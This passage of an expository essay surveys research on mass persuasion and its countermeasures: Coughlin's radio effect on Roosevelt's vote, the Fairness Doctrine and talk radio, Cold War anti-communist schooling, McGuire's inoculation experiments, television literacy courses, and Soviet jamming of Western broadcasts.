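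In October 1939 a committee led by the Kansas newspaper editor William Allen White asked all 44 stations that carried Coughlin for a free slot directly after his programme, to answer him on neutrality. Fifteen agreed, including WJR. The timing mattered because Coughlin's followers may have heard little else. In Gallup data from 1939, people in states where his signal was stronger were less likely to follow radio news or read a daily newspaper, though this is only a comparison between states.

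### What the broadcasts did to Roosevelt's vote

Coughlin supported Franklin Roosevelt at first. In 1933 about two-thirds of his on-air references to the president were favourable and none were hostile. By 1936 almost 80% were hostile and none were favourable, and he had helped found the Union Party to run against Roosevelt. Wang (2021), in *Media, Pulpit, and Populist Persuasion*, used this campaign to estimate how many votes a single broadcaster could move.

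Coughlin's transmitters stood mostly in large northern cities, which differed from the countryside in many ways besides reception, so simply comparing places with good and poor reception would be misleading. Wang used radio engineers' prediction software to calculate both the signal that reached each county in 1936 and the signal it would have received if the earth were smooth. Holding the second figure constant removes the effects of distance and transmitter power. The remaining differences in signal depend mainly on whether a ridge stood between the county and the transmitter, which should have nothing to do with politics. Wang also adjusted for each county's own terrain, population and voting history.

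Across 1,978 counties outside the South, a signal one standard deviation stronger (a typical step up from the average) cut Roosevelt's vote share by 2.4 percentage points. His share there averaged about 57%. Most of the lost votes went to the Republican, Alf Landon. In heavily Catholic counties, the loss was 3.4 points.

Several checks support the result. Signal strength in 1936 did not predict how counties had voted between 1920 and 1932, and stations that did not carry Coughlin had no comparable effect. The estimate also holds when Wang follows the same counties from 1932 to 1936, a period in which Coughlin changed sides. The evidence is weaker for the country as a whole. Coughlin had no stations in the South, and when Wang includes southern counties, the estimated loss falls to 1.4 points, which could be due to chance.

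The online appendix turns this into a persuasion rate. Wang estimates that the same one-step increase in signal raised the share of people who listened regularly by 12.1 points. That is about 20 votes lost for every 100 extra listeners. Some of those listeners would never have voted for Roosevelt, so the calculation also divides by the share he would have won without Coughlin, which Wang puts at 70.7%:

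f = 2.4 / (12.1 × 0.707) = 28%

The figure for Coughlin is more than twice the 11.6% in the first section for the early spread of Fox News, and about three times the 8.9% that Wang lists for Nazi radio before the German election of March 1933. But Wang lists much higher estimates for Fox News by Martin and Yurukoglu (2017), 58% in 2000 and 27–28% between 2004 and 2008. The Coughlin figure is also imprecise, with a standard error of about 8.9 points, so the true figure could plausibly be anywhere from 11% to 46%. The listening data come from a Gallup poll in April 1938 that asked people to remember what they had listened to before the 1936 election, and it records their location only by state.

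The 70.7% starting share also looks too high. Roosevelt won 58.4% in these counties, so a start of 70.7% would mean that Coughlin lowered his share by 12 points. But only about 30% of people outside the South listened regularly, and at 20 lost votes per 100 listeners, the loss would be about 6 points. A starting share of about 64% would fit better, unless Coughlin also swayed many people who rarely tuned in. Using 64% would raise the persuasion rate only to 31%.

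### Persistence and late removal

The effect outlasted the programme. Counties with a one-step stronger signal in 1936 gave Roosevelt a vote share about 3.0 percentage points lower in 1940 and 3.4 points lower in 1944, four years after Coughlin went off the air. The gap narrowed after Roosevelt died in 1945 and disappeared by 1972. Places with better reception of Coughlin's broadcasts in the late 1930s also bought 17% less in war bonds per person in 1944. Cities with a stronger signal were about 10 percentage points more likely to have a branch of the German-American Bund, a pro-Nazi organisation, in 1940. They had been no more likely to have a branch of an earlier pro-Nazi group in 1934, which suggests that Coughlin was not simply popular where such groups already existed.

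Wang's study measures Coughlin's influence while he was broadcasting by comparing places where he could be heard more or less clearly. Measuring the effect of taking him off the air would require similar places where he continued broadcasting after 1940, and there were none. The narrowing gap after 1945 cannot be attributed to the ban either, because Roosevelt, whom Coughlin had attacked, had died.

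The persistence shows that a late removal does nothing for people who have already changed their minds. In the first section's worked example, the block protected people whom the campaign had not yet reached. By the time the NAB's code took effect, Coughlin had been attacking Roosevelt for years and one presidential election was over. The stations could still spare listeners whatever he would have said in the autumn of 1940 and during the war. Nobody has measured that benefit, but it may have been large, since the estimated loss kept growing until 1944, perhaps because the broadcasts of the late 1930s added to it.

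Acting sooner against Coughlin would have prevented more persuasion but been harder to justify. In 1936, an election year, he was a critic of the sitting president, and his openly antisemitic broadcasts came mainly in 1938 and 1939. A rule strict enough to remove him in time to affect the 1936 vote would have removed an opposition speaker during a campaign. Smithsonian magazine draws a comparison with social media companies, which faced the same problem of timing when they suspended Donald Trump's accounts after the 2021 attack on the Capitol.

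### The Fairness Doctrine

The government later adopted the approach Cole had asked for. In September 1939 the FCC's chairman, James Fly, had already said that a station discussing political controversies should give a "well-rounded" account of them. In 1949 the commission made this a formal policy, the Fairness Doctrine. It required licensed stations to give time to controversial issues of public importance and to air contrasting views on them (Pienkny, 2025, *From the Dial to the Aisle*). A station that failed to do so could lose its licence. The FCC based the policy on the public's right to hear different views, not on any individual's right to broadcast.

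The code had limited the airtime people could buy. The Fairness Doctrine let them buy it but required the station to air opposing views, free of charge if necessary. Under such a rule, WJR could hardly have sold Coughlin an hour every week and refused all replies.

The best-known case began with a 15-minute broadcast by Billy James Hargis, a right-wing preacher, on the station WGCB in Red Lion, Pennsylvania. Hargis attacked the journalist Fred Cook, who had written a hostile book about the Republican presidential candidate Barry Goldwater, and accused Cook of communist connections. Cook asked for free time to respond, WGCB refused, and the FCC sided with Cook. In *Red Lion Broadcasting Co. v. FCC* (1969), the Supreme Court unanimously upheld the FCC's decision. It held that the government could limit broadcasters' free speech rights to keep the public airwaves fair.

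Station owners could most easily avoid giving free reply time by avoiding controversy. Talk radio was rare in these years and mostly not political. The doctrine may therefore have limited one-sided broadcasting partly by discouraging all political talk, much as course B in the first section made pupils doubt both true and false headlines. That effect would conflict with the doctrine's first requirement, which was to cover controversial issues.

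### Its use against right-wing radio

The doctrine did not stop a new generation of political preachers from building large networks. By 1964 Carl McIntire was on more than 400 stations, with an estimated audience of 20 million. Hargis and the conservative commentator Clarence Manion were each on more than a hundred. The doctrine existed throughout, but nobody with power pressed stations hard to follow it in these programmes until the 1960s.

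In 1961 the labour leaders Walter and Victor Reuther circulated a memorandum on how to fight the far right. Law & Liberty's *Talk Radio, Take One* reports that they counted Goldwater's supporters as part of the far right and suggested that the tax authorities target non-profit groups that spread right-wing messages. The Cato Institute's *How JFK Censored Right-Wing Radio* adds that President Kennedy, worried about re-election, had the tax service audit hostile broadcasters and the FCC scrutinise them. Within a few years, hundreds of stations had dropped conservative programmes.

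Nearly all of this account comes from the historian Paul Matzko, whose book on the campaign was reviewed in Law & Liberty. Matzko worked in 20 archives, but he calls the episode censorship and has written about it for the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank that generally opposes regulation. The tax audits and the demands for reply time happened together, so it is hard to say how much of the decline the doctrine caused. Even so, the episode shows a weakness in any rule that relies on officials to decide what is balanced. The president these broadcasters attacked also appointed the members of the commission that licensed their stations.

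Matzko later joined two economists to test whether the programmes had changed votes. Engist, Matzko and Merkus (2024), in *Conservative Talk Radio and political persuasion in the US, 1950–1970*, used old station lists to find where and when the shows of McIntire, Manion and Hargis went on air. They then compared how House election results changed in counties after a show arrived with results in counties that had none. ICPSR's *Rediscovering how mid-century conservative talk radio influenced American politics* (2024), a summary by a social science data archive, reports an average gain of almost two percentage points for Republican candidates, along with higher turnout. Writing for the Cato Institute, Matzko puts the gain at 3% within two congressional elections. The gain then partly wore off, as other counties caught up and the government's campaign cut back the shows.

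This design is weaker than Wang's, which relies on terrain, because stations choose their programmes. An owner might have added McIntire because local listeners were already moving to the right. Engist and colleagues looked for such a drift before the shows arrived and found only small, statistically insignificant differences, which makes that explanation less likely. They cannot fully rule out a change that coincided with the shows' arrival, and the South was then leaving the Democratic Party over civil rights. Like Wang, they measure how the broadcasts affected votes, but it remains unknown how many votes the government's campaign against the broadcasts prevented.

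### Repeal and the growth of talk radio

In 1985 the FCC, under Ronald Reagan's administration, concluded that the Fairness Doctrine harmed the public interest and violated the First Amendment. Opponents of the doctrine also argued that it was unnecessary because cable television and the growing number of radio stations let listeners find other views. Congress passed a bill in June 1987 to write the doctrine into law, but Reagan vetoed it, and the commission repealed the rule on 4 August.

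Rush Limbaugh's conservative talk show went into national syndication a year after the Fairness Doctrine's repeal. By 1993 it was on 610 stations and had more than 17 million listeners a week. The number of talk stations grew from 127 to 633 in the ten years after repeal. Limbaugh credited the repeal, arguing that under the old rule activists would have demanded so much reply time that managers would have dropped controversial programmes. He had an interest in preventing the doctrine's return, but the economics support his argument. A station that carried three hours of Limbaugh might have had to give the other side three hours, which could have drawn a much smaller audience.

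Repeal took effect everywhere on the same day, so Pienkny used talk radio's share of listeners in each market in 1980 to find the places it affected more. New shows could enter more easily where that share was small, because they faced less competition. Pienkny used the 1980 share to predict how much talk radio would grow by 1995, then compared how counties voted before and after 1987.

The study covers 576 counties with about two-thirds of the American population. Counties in the top quarter for predicted growth in talk radio moved towards the Republicans by 4.1 points in presidential elections, 3.9 in Senate elections and 5.8 in House elections, compared with the bottom quarter. The two groups had voted alike from 1968 until the gap opened in 1992. Turnout hardly changed, which suggests that talk radio changed minds more than it brought out new voters. Predicted growth in music formats,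 such as easy listening, had no similar effect.

The size of the shift is less certain than its direction. The presidential figure runs from 3.1 to 5.8 points, depending on which other county differences Pienkny takes into account. The House results are so noisy that only one election year, 2002, is statistically significant on its own. The data come from 152 of the larger radio markets, so they leave out most of rural America, where talk radio also became popular. Pienkny also finds that deaths from suicide, drugs and alcohol rose by about 12% more in the most exposed counties, and suggests that listeners came to trust medicine less. That is possible, but because the measure of radio exposure also predicts these deaths, it may be picking up local decline that the study's controls for trade shocks and opioid marketing missed.

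The effects have lasted for more than 30 years, but this is not evidence of persistence in Wang's sense, because the programmes never went off the air. Pienkny's figures compare counties rather than individual listeners, so they don't convert directly into a persuasion rate.

Pienkny's result cannot be attributed entirely to repeal. During the 1980s, satellites made it much cheaper to send one programme to hundreds of stations, which had previously required expensive telephone lines. Small stations that could not afford their own talk show could now carry Limbaugh's. Repeal and satellites both helped talk radio most in places that had little of it before, so the study cannot separate their effects. Some of the growth would probably have happened even with the doctrine in force, as it had for McIntire, but how much would have depended on whether the FCC enforced it.

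## Teaching resistance to persuasion in Cold War America

The Institute for Propaganda Analysis had taught pupils to examine propaganda from every side, but the organisers of most American efforts over the next two decades wanted pupils to reject fascism, racial prejudice or communism. They judged a lesson by whether pupils reached that conclusion. A pupil who has learned only a conclusion is no better at judging an unfamiliar claim, and such teaching can protect false beliefs as well as true ones.

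### A film against prejudice

*Don't Be a Sucker*, a film the Army Signal Corps made for soldiers during the Second World War, taught viewers about propaganda and also told them which side was right. Mike, a young American Freemason, listens to a street speaker who wants to take jobs away from black people and foreigners. He nods along until the speaker attacks Freemasons. A refugee professor then explains how the Nazis won power by turning Germans against one minority after another, and Mike tears up the speaker's pamphlet. The film-makers wanted viewers to recognise this tactic and to give up their own prejudices.

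After the war, cinemas and schools showed a shorter version. In 1947 the American Jewish Committee, an advocacy organisation, set out to measure its effects. Cooper and Schneider (1948), in *Don't Be a Sucker*, describe the main experiment, which took place at a high school in Long Island City, New York. The researchers randomly divided about 1,000 second-year pupils into two groups. At a school assembly, one group watched the film and another about vaccination, while the other group watched the vaccination film and a South American travelogue. Teachers were told not to discuss any of the films. Four weeks later, both groups answered 100 questions. Only about a fifth concerned Nazi Germany or relations between groups in America, so pupils had little reason to connect the questionnaire with the film.

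The final analysis compared 368 pupils who had seen the film with 491 who had not. The researchers had dropped some pupils to match the groups in age, religion and family background. This shrank the film group by about a quarter, which weakens the protection that random assignment gives. However, the two groups answered the unrelated questions alike.

| Statement | Pupils | Agreed, no film | Agreed, film |
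|---|---|---|---|
| Hitler improved conditions for "pure Germans" before the war | Protestants | 52% | 26% |
| The Nazis persecuted Catholics as much as Jews | Catholics | 61% | 72% |
| In a depression, jobs should go first to people born in America | Academic-track pupils from native-born families who held some prejudice | 49% | 27% |
| What happened in Germany could never happen in America | All | 29% | 29% |
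| In America, hardly anyone would listen to a man spreading race hate | Less prejudiced pupils | 19% | 29% |

The film clearly changed what Protestant pupils believed about Germany. Half of those who would have credited Hitler with helping "pure Germans" no longer did, a persuasion rate of 50%. But the film also made Catholic pupils more likely to agree with a false statement. The Nazis did persecute Catholics, but they murdered about six million Jews. Cooper and Schneider had deliberately used extreme wording and counted agreement as a success, so they scored the film well for making Catholic pupils less accurate.

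The film did not reduce prejudice. The researchers scored each pupil on eight questions about black and Jewish people, and 26% of the pupils in each group fell into the two most prejudiced categories. Pupils who accepted the film's account of Germany were not noticeably less prejudiced than those who rejected it.

On some questions the film had the opposite of its intended effect, which Cooper and Schneider call a "boomerang". Less prejudiced pupils became more confident that Americans would ignore a racist speaker. Among minority pupils on the commercial track, the share who thought America had too many minorities for any one of them to be persecuted rose from 26% to nearly half.

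Interviews with other audiences suggest why. In the film, most of the American crowd shrugs and walks away from the speaker, and many viewers took this as proof that Americans had too much sense to follow a Hitler. They thought Mike, the one person who falls for the speech, was unusually gullible. The film-makers had also cast a handsome actor, Kurt Krueger, as the German who follows the Nazis and dies for it, and one girl reported that her schoolmates whistled at him.

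The film did make pupils dislike soapbox speakers more, but this is closer to general distrust than to better judgement. The results for particular groups are somewhat uncertain, because the researchers made many such comparisons and a few would show differences by chance. Pupils saw the film only once, with no class discussion, so the study provides little evidence of what a good teacher could have done with it.

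### Americanism versus Communism

For most of the 1950s, teachers avoided the subject of communism because they feared losing their jobs. Nebraska told its schools to cover it in 1955, but in one survey fewer than half of the teachers had spent even one lesson on it. Ignorance of communism began to look dangerous after the Soviet Union launched Sputnik, the first artificial satellite, in 1957. The American Legion, a veterans' organisation that had wanted the subject kept out of classrooms, now called for courses on communism's "fallacies", according to Time's *Reading, 'Riting & Reds*.

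In 1961 Florida's legislature required every high-school senior to take a six-week course called "Americanism versus Communism". According to Scribner's history of these courses, *Make Your Voice Heard*, the law required "objective" facts but also instruction in the "evils" and "false doctrines" of communism. Within a year, five other states had passed similar laws and 34 more had made the subject compulsory within existing social studies classes. *Time* named only Florida and Louisiana as requiring classes in every high school, so the total depends on what counts as a requirement.

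Right-wing groups wanted Florida to teach only the case against communism. They feared that pupils, especially black pupils, would get "the wrong ideas about communism" if the course compared it with American democracy. Education officials kept the comparison, but it was often crude. A typical chart set "respect for the individual" beside "the individual exists to serve the state". Tennessee's legislators ordered schools to show the propaganda film *Communism on the Map*. Louisiana had the anti-communist campaigner Fred Schwarz train its teachers, on the grounds that schools should teach communism "as a medical school teaches cancer or tuberculosis".

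Some schools tried to use lessons on communism to teach judgement. Chicago pupils compared what Stalin and Thomas Jefferson had written about the rights of minorities. Atlanta's school board told teachers that a class need not reach agreement. Delaware suggested a debate on whether the American economy produced more than a state-run one. But Scribner found that schools in the North and South used nearly identical guidelines and textbooks, partly because northern officials had introduced the subject to stop conservative legislators from introducing it themselves. In Pleasantville, Iowa, members of the school board forbade teachers to say anything about communism that was not in the textbook, and more than half the staff resigned.

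Florida had also passed its law before it had teachers for the course. In 1962 Duval County had 5,000 seniors due to take it and no trained teachers. Schools often resorted to lectures in the auditorium.

A state test asked pupils which of four statements was false. The intended answer was the statement that a person could be both a Communist and a loyal American. Two-thirds of the pupils chose it, but fewer than half scored even 70% on the whole test. The question measured whether pupils knew the state's position, which they could learn without believing, and did not require them to assess evidence. No one seems to have done a sound evaluation of pupils' attitudes.

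Only testimony survives, much of it hostile. Former pupils who wrote about Florida's course mostly dismissed it as propaganda, and one recalled that it celebrated Americans' ability to order goods from the Sears catalogue. People with a grievance are more likely to write about a school course, so these accounts can't show what most pupils thought.

Some pupils applied the lessons to their own country. In the Lincoln-Sudbury district of Massachusetts, pupils asked their teacher, Paul Mitchell, to explain how their indoctrination differed from the Soviet kind. Mitchell took leave for graduate study, drove 17,000 miles around Russia, and came back with a course built on conflicting sources. One of his pupils later led the Young Socialist Alliance. In Milwaukee, about 200 teenagers attended a 1963 conference on alternatives to Soviet communism, and 450 came the next year for a critical discussion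 of American policy in Africa. By the 1970s, the question "How free are Americans, really?" could arise from lessons that touched on communism.

Scribner's explanation is that the courses gave pupils two incompatible instructions: to examine evidence impartially and to conclude that America was better. Pupils who took the first instruction seriously also examined the claim that America was better. This explanation fits the cases well, but many of them come from unusual schools with gifted teachers. Civil rights and the Vietnam War would have produced young critics of the government in any case, and Scribner doesn't claim that the courses were the main cause. Few states still had a separate unit by the 1970s, though Florida and Louisiana kept theirs until the Cold War ended in 1991.

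### The inoculation experiments

Another weakness of Florida's test was that it recorded pupils' answers when nobody was arguing with them. Psychologists had already begun to study what happens to a belief when someone attacks it.

In an early experiment published in 1953, Arthur Lumsdaine and Irving Janis compared a one-sided message, which gave only arguments for its conclusion, with a two-sided message, which also raised arguments against it. Both messages were about how soon the Soviet Union could produce atomic bombs in large numbers. When listeners later heard the opposite case, those who had heard the two-sided message held on to its conclusion better. It was unclear whether they had benefited from the opposing arguments alone or from hearing them together with supporting arguments.

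In *The Effectiveness of Supportive and Refutational Defenses in Immunizing and Restoring Beliefs* (1961), the psychologist William McGuire tried to separate these explanations. He assumed that people protect their beliefs mainly by avoiding opposing arguments. Someone who has never heard a belief questioned is therefore confident but defenceless, like a person raised in a germ-free room. Hearing a weak attack together with its refutation should prompt that person to build a defence.

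To find beliefs that nobody attacked, McGuire used "cultural truisms", claims so widely shared that people rarely hear them disputed. He chose four about health, including "Everyone should brush his teeth after every meal if at all possible". His subjects were 168 psychology students at the University of Illinois, who thought they were helping to develop a test of analytical thinking. The experiment took place in a single two-hour session:

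1. Students read a defence of about 600 words. A supportive defence gave two reasons for the belief. A refutational defence described two arguments against it and answered them. Some students read both kinds.
2. They then read an attack of about the same length, which used either the arguments they had just seen refuted or two new ones.
3. They rated their agreement with each belief on a scale from 1 to 15.

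One refutational defence of the belief that everyone should see a doctor once a year answered the objections that check-ups would swamp medical services and interfere with specialisation. The new arguments in one attack were that check-ups would encourage hypochondria and lead people to put off seeing a doctor about symptoms until their next appointment.

Each student was tested on all four beliefs under different conditions. For comparison, some beliefs were attacked without a defence, and others were neither attacked nor defended. Agreement averaged 12.44 with no messages and 9.94 after an attack alone, a drop of 2.50 points. The table gives average agreement when the defence came before the attack.

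| Defence | Attack used the refuted arguments | Attack used new arguments |
|---|---|---|
| Supportive only | Not applicable | 10.54 |
| Refutational only | 12.16 | 9.96 |
| Both | 11.51 | 11.25 |

Refutation alone prevented 89% of the damage when the attack repeated the refuted arguments, but less than 1% when the arguments were new. Supporting reasons alone prevented 24%, which could have been due to chance. Together, they prevented 63% of the damage from familiar arguments and 52% from new ones. McGuire concluded that refutations make people realize their belief is vulnerable, and that people then use supporting reasons they would otherwise have ignored as obvious.

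Before any attack, the supportive defence raised average agreement to 13.48, more than any other defence did, but it gave the least protection overall. A school that checked only whether pupils agreed at the end of a lesson would therefore have chosen the least protective lesson. A New Hampshire principal quoted by Scribner similarly complained that anti-communist textbooks "trump every communist ace before it is played".

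When McGuire gave some students the defence soon after the attack, it worked about as well as it did beforehand. This result also fits the vaccine comparison badly, because a vaccine has to come before the disease. McGuire suspected that the session was too short to reveal any effect of order.

Timing may also explain the failure against new arguments. In an earlier experiment, Papageorgis and McGuire had found that refuting some arguments did protect against others. That experiment and a similar one had left days between the defence and the attack, and McGuire suggested that people need time to think of their own supporting arguments.

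### The Korean War story

McGuire's 1961 paper on inoculation derives its hypotheses from the idea that people avoid opposing arguments, and presents the work as a follow-up to Lumsdaine and Janis. It does not mention Korea, though popular accounts often say that McGuire developed inoculation in response to the Korean War. Americans feared at the time that Chinese captors had "brainwashed" prisoners with communist arguments. The war did not produce an unusual number of defectors, but it did set off years of research on the mind under stress, according to a New Republic review of Dimsdale's history of brainwashing.

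The prisoners may still have inspired the research, since researchers seldom record in their papers what first made them curious. McGuire titled a 1970 magazine article "A Vaccine for Brainwash". The story is better evidence of how he later explained the research to the public than of how it began.

### From toothbrushing to politics

McGuire doubted that all of his results would apply to controversial beliefs. People who hold a disputed opinion already know that others attack it, so they don't need a refutation to alert them. They should be more willing to use supporting reasons, and might even avoid a refutation because it reminds them of strong arguments on the other side. He also warned that his students had to read an authoritative-sounding text. In ordinary life, people can turn away from a message, or hear it from friends whose approval they want.

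An early test on a disputed belief, *Immunization of a controverted belief through group discussion*, found that people who had to defend their position against a written attack later resisted persuasion better than a control group, but no better than people who had discussed the subject without any attack. The discussion alone may have produced the resistance, in which case the vaccine comparison isn't needed to explain it.

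Later experiments were more favourable. *Inoculation Theory* (Kitsch, Cooley and colleagues, 2020), a review for the American military, cites successful tests on genetically modified food, marijuana and animal testing. It also reports a statistical summary of 54 studies with more than 10,000 participants. On average, inoculation produced more resistance than supportive messages or no message, and the resistance extended to new arguments. The protection began to fade after about 13 days. Stronger warnings of an attack did not increase resistance, although the theory predicts they should. So inoculation can work on contested subjects, but perhaps not for the reason McGuire proposed.

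Politics raises another difficulty, because someone has to decide which beliefs deserve protection. McGuire's method makes people harder to argue out of a belief, whether or not it is true. One of the four truisms was that everyone should have a chest X-ray every year, which American doctors no longer recommend. He told his students afterwards that all the messages, including the defences, were propaganda and not necessarily based on the evidence.

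Teaching people to judge for themselves can weaken inoculation against persuasion. Kitsch and colleagues describe a 2013 experiment by Banas and Miller on September 11 conspiracy theories. A one-page inoculation made a 40-minute film clip less persuasive, but it worked less well on people who had first read an explanation of how inoculation works, with advice to consider both sides and think for themselves. Modern inoculation games and prebunking videos try to avoid this problem by teaching people to spot manipulation techniques, much as lessons on the seven devices did.

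### Courses in watching television

The "critical viewing" courses of the late 1970s and 1980s also returned to teaching people how to judge messages, this time television messages. In 1978 the federal Office of Education commissioned four of these courses, for audiences from young children to adults.

*Instructional Practices in Media Literacy Education and their Impact on Students' Learning* (Hobbs and Frost, 1998) lists what media literacy teaching usually involved by the 1990s. Pupils looked at their own viewing habits, worked out who had made a programme and why, and studied how production techniques convey a point of view. They also learned how the need to sell audiences to advertisers shapes what appears on screen. Teachers could cover all of this without saying which side of a political dispute was right.

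Few schools taught resistance to persuasion. Hobbs and Frost cite a 1991 history by Brown, which found that only four of the country's more than 15,000 school districts had tried to develop such teaching in this first phase. They add that programmes were hard to sustain and that most depended on one teacher working alone, so fewer than four may have lasted. Individual teachers elsewhere could still use the published materials, but nobody seems to have counted how many did.

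Hobbs and Frost blame the emphasis on producing materials instead of training teachers. The kits were often expensive, took a lot of preparation, and went out of date as television changed. Publishers also had to reach teachers through thousands of separate school systems. Florida's anti-communist course was poor, and its teachers were untrained too, but a state law requiring every senior to take it gave it a wider reach than the television courses ever had.

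Most evaluations of the television courses covered very few pupils, usually a single class. With one class, researchers can't separate the effect of the course from the effect of the teacher.

Hobbs and Frost's own study was larger. In a small Massachusetts district, some teachers took between 35 and 56 hours of training and then designed their own lessons. The ninth grade had four teams of about 65 pupils, each with a different approach. Pupils did better at analysing a television news report if their teachers combined analysis with making media, used film and video often, and did not rely entirely on ready-made materials. The teachers had chosen their approaches, so the best results may have come from the teachers' enthusiasm rather than their methods. The test measured skills such as identifying a report's purpose and point of view, but not resistance to its message.

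## Jamming, foreign broadcasting and official exposure in the Cold War

While American schools experimented with lessons in resisting persuasion, the Soviet Union tried to stop its citizens from hearing foreign broadcasts. It began jamming the Russian broadcasts of Voice of America (VOA), the United States government's station, in February 1948, and the BBC's in April. Jamming means transmitting noise or other sound on a station's frequency so that listeners can't make out the programme.

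The main target of Soviet jamming was Radio Liberty, an American station that reported on Soviet affairs in Russian and other Soviet languages. The CIA secretly funded it until the early 1970s. The Soviet Union jammed it continuously from its first broadcasts in March 1953 until November 1988. Jamming of VOA and the BBC followed diplomacy more closely. It stopped in 1963, resumed with the invasion of Czechoslovakia in 1968, stopped again in 1973, returned in August 1980 as strikes spread in Poland, and ended in 1987.

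### How jamming worked

Western stations broadcast on short waves, which reflect off the ionosphere, an electrically charged part of the upper atmosphere, and return to earth far beyond the horizon. A signal from the Spanish coast could reach Moscow by bouncing off the ionosphere above Poland.

According to *Radio Jamming in the Soviet Union* (Pleikys, 2006), long-range jammers of 50 to 500 kilowatts sent noise to regions 500 to 3,000 kilometres away. Cities also had local jammers of 1 to 20 kilowatts, with a range of about 30 kilometres. Operators at listening posts a few kilometres from these transmitters scanned the dial, judged how clearly each foreign station could be heard, and telephoned the transmitter staff with the frequencies to block. The jammers used electronic noise against the stations that Moscow considered most hostile. They used a distorted Soviet music programme or, from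 1976, a tape that blended the voices of two Russian announcers against the others.

The Soviet jamming network had large gaps. *Memorandum to Central Committee from Politburo Members Ligachev and Chebrikov on Jamming* (1986) reported 13 long-range centres, which covered about 30% of Soviet territory, and local jammers in 81 cities. Together they covered areas where 100 to 130 million people lived, less than half the population, "with varying effectiveness". Chebrikov ran the KGB, so he had no reason to understate what the jammers could do.

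Listeners drove to country cottages beyond the range of the city jammers, or altered their radios to pick up wavelengths that Soviet sets did not cover. Broadcasters took advantage of the ionosphere, which stops reflecting the higher short-wave frequencies after dark. Once night had fallen on jammers far to the east, their noise on those frequencies no longer reached listeners further west. Radio Beijing sometimes played its Russian programmes backwards. The jammers did not block these broadcasts, but monitors in Moscow taped them, reversed them and sent transcripts to the KGB.

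### What it cost

Jamming takes more transmitters than broadcasting because a jammer has to cover every frequency in every place that matters, while a broadcaster needs only one clear frequency. The Hoover Institution's *Cold War Broadcasting Impact*, a report on a 2004 conference, says that the Soviet Union eventually built some 3,000 transmitters to block about 150 Western ones. Pleikys estimates that at least 1,600 jammers shut down in the Soviet Union, Czechoslovakia and Bulgaria at the end of 1988. Even the lower count amounts to more than ten jammers for each Western transmitter.

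Estimates of jamming's monetary cost vary much more. In 1980 the news agency NZPA reported a BBC figure of $425,000 a day, or about $155 million a year. In 1987 the Los Angeles Times' *Jamming Elsewhere* cited British experts who put it at $1.2 billion a year, more than all Western governments combined spent on the broadcasts. The Heritage Foundation's *Losing the War of Ideas in Eastern Europe* gave a range of $750 million to $1.2 billion while arguing against cuts to the American stations' budgets. All these figures come from the broadcasters' side, and the highest is almost eight times the lowest. It is credible that jamming cost more than broadcasting, but the size of the difference is unknown.

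The expense did matter to Soviet officials. Ligachev and Chebrikov wrote that good jamming across the whole country was technically difficult and required "considerable material resources". They proposed to stop jamming VOA, the BBC and two Asian stations and use the freed equipment to jam Radio Liberty and three others. When jamming of VOA stopped in 1987, the Los Angeles Times reported that two of the transmitters were already jamming Radio Liberty and its sister station for Eastern Europe, Radio Free Europe.

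### Who still listened

Radio Liberty could not run surveys inside the Soviet Union, so from 1972 to 1990 its researchers had independent institutes interview more than 50,000 Soviet citizens travelling abroad. R. Eugene Parta, who directed the research in the 1980s, describes the method in the Hoover Institution's *Measuring the Audience to Western Broadcasters in the USSR*. Travellers were more often male, urban, educated and Communist than other citizens, so the researchers used a computer model from the Massachusetts Institute of Technology to adjust for these differences. They had no way to correct for the state's vetting of travellers for loyalty, which may have made those interviewed reluctant to admit hearing Radio Liberty.

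The station also had an interest in finding a large audience, but Soviet sociologists concluded from their own studies in the 1970s that more than half of the urban population listened to foreign radio fairly regularly. The table gives Parta's estimates of weekly reach among adults, from the Hoover Institution's *Trends in Listening to Western Broadcasters in the USSR*.

| Year | Main Western stations jammed | Radio Liberty | Any Western station |
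|---|---|---|---|
| 1980 | Radio Liberty only, until August | About 7% | About 25% |
| 1985 | All | About 10% | 25.6% |
| 1986 | All | About 10% | 18.9% |
| 1989 | None | 16.8% (second half) | About 25% |

Radio Liberty's audience rose by two-thirds once people could hear it clearly. But most of the new listeners came from other Western stations, so jamming Radio Liberty after those stations were clear had largely shifted its audience to them. The same kind of substitution weakened the block in the first section's worked example.

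Jamming all the main stations reduced listening more than jamming only some of them, but weekly reach doesn't show this, because someone who catches five minutes of news through the noise counts the same as someone who listens every night. The total audience had recovered by 1984 from the jamming that resumed in 1980, but about half of the listeners in one survey said they tuned in less often than before, and people listened for shorter periods.

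The audience fell most sharply in 1986, when jamming had not changed. Parta links this to glasnost, Mikhail Gorbachev's policy of openness, which made Soviet newspapers and television livelier. If he is right, better domestic media drew away more listeners in one year than jamming had in several. The evidence is mixed. In a 1987 study, most of the listeners who said glasnost had changed their habits were listening to foreign radio more, but that group would not have included people who had given it up. Audiences also grew again after jamming ended, while the Soviet press was still opening up.

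### Radio Liberty and the vote for Yeltsin

A station can have a large audience without changing its opinions. According to the Hoover Institution, most of Radio Liberty's listeners were Soviet citizens with liberal views, and hardliners listened much less. A simple comparison of listeners with non-listeners would therefore overstate the station's influence by including opinions that people already held.

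Garcia-Arenas (2016), in *Essays on political economy*, avoided this problem by using differences in the ionosphere, which affect how well shortwave signals travel and are unrelated to politics. Garcia-Arenas used NASA's measurements of the ionosphere to estimate how available Radio Liberty was in each Russian electoral district, much as Wang used hills to estimate the reception of Father Coughlin's broadcasts. In Russia's first presidential election, in June 1991, greater availability raised the vote for Boris Yeltsin and reduced support for the communists. Both effects were statistically significant, and placebo tests supported them.

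The Soviet Union had stopped jamming Radio Liberty more than two years earlier, and Russians could now read criticism of the party in their own newspapers and had a real choice of candidates. The result is good evidence that a foreign station can influence votes in an open election. It is much weaker evidence of what foreign stations achieved in the previous four decades, when listeners had no such vote to cast.

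### West German television in the East

Most of East Germany could receive West German television, which was in the viewers' own language and was not jammed. Many scholars and politicians assumed that this exposure to Western politics and prosperity had weakened the communist government.

In *Opium for the Masses*, Kern and Hainmueller (2009) tested that assumption with a natural experiment. Distance from the Western transmitters and unfavourable terrain prevented good reception in the Dresden district, in the south-east. Between November 1988 and February 1989, an East German youth research institute surveyed 3,564 people, mostly in their teens and twenties, in Dresden and seven other districts. Respondents filled in unmarked questionnaires in groups and put them in a sealed urn. About a third of those who answered the question in Dresden ever watched West German television, compared with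 98% in the other districts, most of them daily.

Kern and Hainmueller divided the difference in attitudes between Dresden and the other districts by the difference in viewing. For agreement with Marxism-Leninism, a gap of about 0.10 points on a four-point scale, divided by a 0.66 gap in viewing, gives an effect of about 0.15 points. The New Haven canvassing study in the first section needed the same correction because the canvassers failed to reach most of the people they targeted.

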